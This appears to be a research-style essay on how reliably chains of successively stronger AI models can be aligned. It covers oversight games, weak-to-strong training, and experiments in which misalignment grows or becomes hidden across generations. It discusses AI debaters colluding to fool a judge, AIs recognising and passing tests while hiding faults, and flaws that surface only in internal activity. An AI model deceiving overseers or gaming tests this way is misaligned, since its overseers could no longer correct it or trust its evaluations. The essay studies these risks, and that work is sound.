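Suppose each link in an alignment chain works independently with probability p. A chain of N links then works with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, a chain of 3 links works 73% of the time and a chain of 10 only 35%. At p = 0.98, a chain of 10 works 82% of the time, so ten links at 0.98 are safer than three at 0.9.

The more steps a chain has, the more reliable each step must be. Covering a distance of 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) takes 4 steps of 2 OOMs or 20 steps of 0.4 OOMs. For a 90% chance that the whole chain works, each step has to succeed 97.4% of the time in the 4-step chain and 99.5% of the time in the 20-step chain.

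This formula favours short chains only because it gives every link the same p. In practice, fewer links mean larger steps, which are probably riskier.

### How risk depends on the size of a step

Let D be the whole distance, so that each of N equal steps has size D/N. Suppose the chance that a link fails is c × (step size)^a, where c sets the overall level of risk and a determines how quickly risk rises with step size. Small risks roughly add up, so the total is about

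N × c × (D/N)^a = c × D^a × N^(1−a)

If a is above 1, doubling a step more than doubles its risk, and taking more steps makes the chain safer. If a is below 1, more steps make it more dangerous. The table shows the chance that at least one link fails over 8 OOMs, using the invented assumption that a step of 2 OOMs fails 10% of the time:

| | 4 steps of 2 OOMs | 8 steps of 1 OOM | 20 steps of 0.4 OOMs |
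|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 34% | 44% | 60% |
| a = 1 | 34% | 34% | 33% |
| a = 2 | 34% | 18% | 8% |

Some risks don't shrink with the step. A bug in the training code can spoil a small update as easily as a large one. If each link also carries a fixed risk b, the total is about

N × b + c × D^a × N^(1−a)

When a is above 1, this total is lowest at

N = D × ((a − 1) × c ÷ b)^(1/a)

With a = 2, a fixed risk of 1% and the other numbers as before, the best chain has about 13 steps and fails 23% of the time. A chain of 4 steps fails 37% of the time and a chain of 40 steps 36%.

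The best step size in this example is about 0.6 OOMs whatever the value of D, so a developer could choose a sensible step size without knowing how far away superintelligence is. The developer would still need to know how risk changes with step size, and the evidence on that comes from small experiments.

### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to defeat the supervision. They gave each AI an Elo rating in each role and measured its general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. In their model, skill at the game stays flat until an AI is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and finally levels off.

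They then worked out what happens in a chain. With n steps, the first Guard oversees a Houdini that is 1/n of the way up to the final target. If the Guard wins, that Houdini becomes the Guard for the next game, and the chain works only if the Guard wins every game. When skill at the game rises by one point for each point of general ability, the chance of success is

(1 + 10^((h + Δ/n)/400))^(−n)

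Here Δ is the total gap in general ability, and h is the Houdini's advantage over a Guard of equal ability. A negative h means the game favours the Guard.

For a gap of 800 points and a game that favours the Guard by 800 points, the formula gives a success rate of 50% with one step, 83% with two, 88% with five and 78% with twenty. Very long chains do worse because a Guard that oversees its equal still fails about 1% of the time. This 1% plays the same role as the fixed risk per link in the simpler model.

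In games that strongly favour the Guard, the best number of steps is about Δ × ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points. A model with a 174-point lead would win about 73% of votes on Chatbot Arena. That is roughly the gap between Meta's Llama 3 70B and the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in early 2025.

Dividing the gap into smaller steps helps only if overseers have an advantage over systems as capable as themselves. If the game is even or favours the Houdini, a single step is best, though it may have little chance of working. In an even game with a gap of 800 points, one step succeeds 1% of the time and five steps succeed 0.2% of the time.

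Debate is one way to give them that advantage. Engels and colleagues tested a version in which two AI debaters (the Houdinis) argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and an AI judge (the Guard) read the transcript and picked a winner. On 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two of three other question sets gave a similar result, and on the third, capability made little difference to either side.

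Although that pattern is encouraging, the predicted success rate is low. For a gap of 400 points, the best number of steps gives a 51.7% chance of success, while a judge who guessed would get a single debate right 50% of the time. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games in the study. By comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the American standard for nuclear reactors, which is a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000.

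The models in the study spanned only 274 rating points, so the figure for 400 points is an extrapolation. The experiments tested only single games, and the results for chains assume that the links are independent. Real debaters might cooperate to fool the judge. But the analysis counts one wrong verdict as a failed link, whereas a developer training a successor would use many thousands of verdicts. A judge that was right somewhat more than half the time could still be useful if its mistakes weren't systematic. The study is therefore better evidence that some number of steps is best than that oversight would fail half the time.

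### Training through intermediate models

An earlier experiment tested a chain directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used weak models to train stronger ones, as a stand-in for people training superhuman AI. The team was at OpenAI and included Gao and Aschenbrenner. They first trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a larger model on those labels and measured

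performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size and almost nothing when it was very small. Of the three tasks, reward modelling (predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people will prefer) is the closest to real alignment work, and students usually recovered only about 10% on it.

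The team then tried bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next. They used two intermediate sizes, so each chain had three links. Bootstrapping clearly helped on chess puzzles, where accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

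This fits the idea that the value of small steps depends on how risk grows with step size. In chess, the share of the gap recovered fell as the gap widened, so several small steps did better than one large one. In the other two tasks, the share stayed about the same or rose, so small steps helped little. If that holds for future systems, bootstrapping would help least on the task most like alignment.

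A better training method sometimes mattered more than the number of steps. Burns and colleagues also rewarded students for being confident in their own answers, even when they disagreed with the supervisor. For the largest gap on language tasks, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% in a single step, mainly because students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the gap was small, so a method that suits large steps may not suit small ones.

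The experiment probably makes the problem look easier than it is. The student models had already been pretrained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, while a superhuman model may have abilities that nobody has written about. The experiment's models also spanned 7 OOMs of pretraining compute, so three equal steps would be about 2.3 OOMs each, nearly six times the step between named versions in 2026.

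Later work partly supports small steps. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains in alignment when the supervisor and student were closer in size. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. But larger students also gained more from supervision. Going from a supervisor with 3 billion parameters to a student with 7 billion worked better than going from 1.5 to 3 billion, although the size ratios are similar. Later steps in a chain could therefore be easier in this respect.

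Theoretical work suggests that the supervisor's quality largely limits how well the student can perform. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend mainly on how accurate the supervisor is on new examples and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training the student for too long on the weak supervisor's labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its framework, the supervisor's bias carries over to the student. In one of its tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

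By 2026, AI could do some alignment research itself. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. A team of Claude agents then raised this to 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement did not carry over to a production model.

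A later paper with almost the same title, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reported more success with transfer. AI agents looked for ways to fix ten alignment failures, including deception. Their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced human researchers. This is some evidence that a fix can still work on a larger model, although an alignment chain would need fixes to transfer many times.

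### Do errors grow or fade along the chain?

The formula p^N assumes that links fail independently, but several links could fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's alignment method doesn't work above human level, and that otherwise it works at every link. Each link then has a 10% chance of failing, but a chain of any length has a 90% chance of succeeding. If the links failed independently, a chain of ten would have only a 35% chance.

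Long chains are worse when errors build up. If the risk of failure starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point at each link, a chain of ten links succeeds 57% of the time, compared with 90% if the risk stays at 1%.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports errors of this kind. The experiment started with 20 harmful requests that a model refused or answered safely. In the version with the largest effect, the model answered each request with a harmless cue attached, such as the word "Excellent", and was then trained to give the same answer without the cue. The updated model produced the answers for the next round.

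All the original answers were safe, yet the models became steadily less safe. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, the share that Qwen3 14B complied with rose from 31% to 97%, and the share for Phi-4 14B rose from 26% to 94%. The models didn't get worse at mathematics or following instructions. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is worrying for a chain in which each model is more capable than the last.

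Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round of training amplifies the change. Neither the cue "Do not help with my request" nor training on randomly chosen harmless requests made the models less safe. The headline figures come from the least safe stage of each run, excluding stages when the model produced nonsense. A developer who tested the model after each round would easily have noticed the change, since compliance with harmful requests is simple to measure, but a flaw that tests don't reveal would be more dangerous.

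In another experiment, an inherited trait faded but became harder to detect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model to name the owl when asked to choose an animal. It then generated number sequences, and a filter removed any that contained words. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on the remaining sequences and generated the data for the next copy, and so on for ten generations.

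The first model mentioned owls every time, the next generation 56% of the time and the tenth 21%. Without the standard instructions used in its training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed the trait on all 20 test prompts. Adding the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original's activity made the original mention owls about 19% of the time, even without the standard instructions. A developer who looked only at behaviour could therefore approve a model that still carried an inherited flaw.

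The experiment followed a harmless preference through three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because the first models in those chains produced plenty of usable data. In another chain, where little data passed the filter, the preference disappeared. Vo and colleagues also cite a similar study by Roe and colleagues, in which seven traits mostly weakened or stayed the same.

Errors may have grown in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment because they kept training the same model, and faded in Vo and colleagues' experiment because they began each generation with a fresh copy. If so, repeated reinforcement learning on one pretrained model would be riskier than starting each generation from scratch. But the two experiments differ in many other respects, and nobody has tested this explanation by tracking the same trait under both methods.

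Errors can also affect the tests developers use to choose the next model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if developers update an AI evaluator using outputs it previously approved, each round may reinforce its blind spots. A later model might then pass only because the evaluator has the same flaw.

### Could each model correct the last one's errors?

*Corrigibility* (2017), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the best-known reason to expect errors to shrink from one model generation to the next. An AI is corrigible if it helps people understand it, correct its mistakes and stay in control. Most agents would want their successors to share their own preferences, so a distorted goal would persist or drift further. A corrigible AI instead wants its successor to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences imperfectly,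 it knows that the overseer would want the successor to understand them better.

In Christiano's view, a chain of AI systems would correct small alignment errors rather than let them grow, which he calls a broad basin of attraction. Developers would have to get the first system close enough to aligned, and later systems would fix the errors that remained.

We can add correction to the simple model by supposing that each link makes a good model bad 10% of the time, and that a bad model still produces a good successor 50% of the time. As the chain grows, the chance that its latest model is good settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Without correction, it would be 35% after ten links and 12% after twenty. If Christiano is right, the number of links matters much less than it does in the p^N model.

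Christiano's argument favours small steps, because it holds only if no successor jumps to a completely different part of the landscape. A large gain in capability seems more likely to cause such a jump. But a small gain doesn't guarantee a small change in goals, and Christiano accepts that some seemingly small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin. He also accepts that corrigibility learned from training could fail in unfamiliar situations.

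*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) objects that corrigibility alone isn't enough. People and AI would also have to converge on good values, for instance when deciding how to change their own minds or how to handle messages that AI has optimised to persuade them. If people's values became distorted, a corrigible AI could faithfully help them make things worse.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) challenges the case for many small steps more directly. It compares AI development to building the first cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders can find and repair leaks, but no number of lake tests will show how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Likewise, testing can fix an AI's visible faults without revealing those that would appear only after it had worked on many research projects and redesigned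 parts of itself.

The essay also considers going through these changes slowly and testing throughout. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI would recognise the tests and pass them, and that training against a bad behaviour might hide the problem without removing its cause. This seems right for faults that an AI has both the ability and a reason to hide, but it is less convincing for faults like those Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, which a test after every round would have caught. Small steps are therefore most useful while tests can still detect problems, probably early in the chain.

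### Do later links become harder?

Some alignment researchers worry that steady exponential progress will make each jump between generations larger than the last. Suppose the longest coding task a model can complete doubles with each generation, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The five jumps are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. If risk is proportional to the size of the jump and the first jump has a 1% risk, the fifth has a 16% risk. The whole chain then succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 95% if every jump had a 1% risk. Keeping every jump to one hour would take 31 jumps instead of 5.

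The usual reply is that the size of a step depends on the unit. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is an equal step, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in roughly straight lines for years at a time. A doubling may also be a smaller change than it sounds. If a model completes one-hour tasks half the time, it should complete a two-hour task made of two such parts about a quarter of the time. A model that can handle tasks twice as long would complete it half the time. But the work of overseeing a more capable system may not divide so neatly.

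The answer depends on which unit best predicts the difficulty of oversight. In Engels and colleagues' model, the result depends on the difference in Elo, so equal steps in Elo don't automatically become riskier. This counts in favour of the reply, but their experiments covered only a narrow range of models, all well below today's best.

Gao points out that capability is easier to check than alignment, which is another reason to expect later links to be harder. If a company moves to the next model whenever capability improves, alignment may fall further behind at each link. Smaller steps don't solve this, because at each step the company can still check capability but not alignment.

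Automated researchers could produce far more alignment work, but that might not solve the problem either, because someone would still have to recognise which work was good. Gao suggests looking for a property that guarantees alignment and is easier to check, even if it is much harder to achieve. A company could then use more of its computing power to meet this stricter standard. He has only tentative ideas about what the property might be.

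Checking also takes time, and a longer chain leaves less time per model unless progress slows down. If a company covered 8 OOMs in a year, a chain of 4 links would allow three months per model and a chain of 20 about 18 days. If a thorough check took a month and the company waited for each result, the chain of 20 would need at least 20 months. A waiting period like those Amodei proposed would reserve some time for checking, but only if the company used it for testing.
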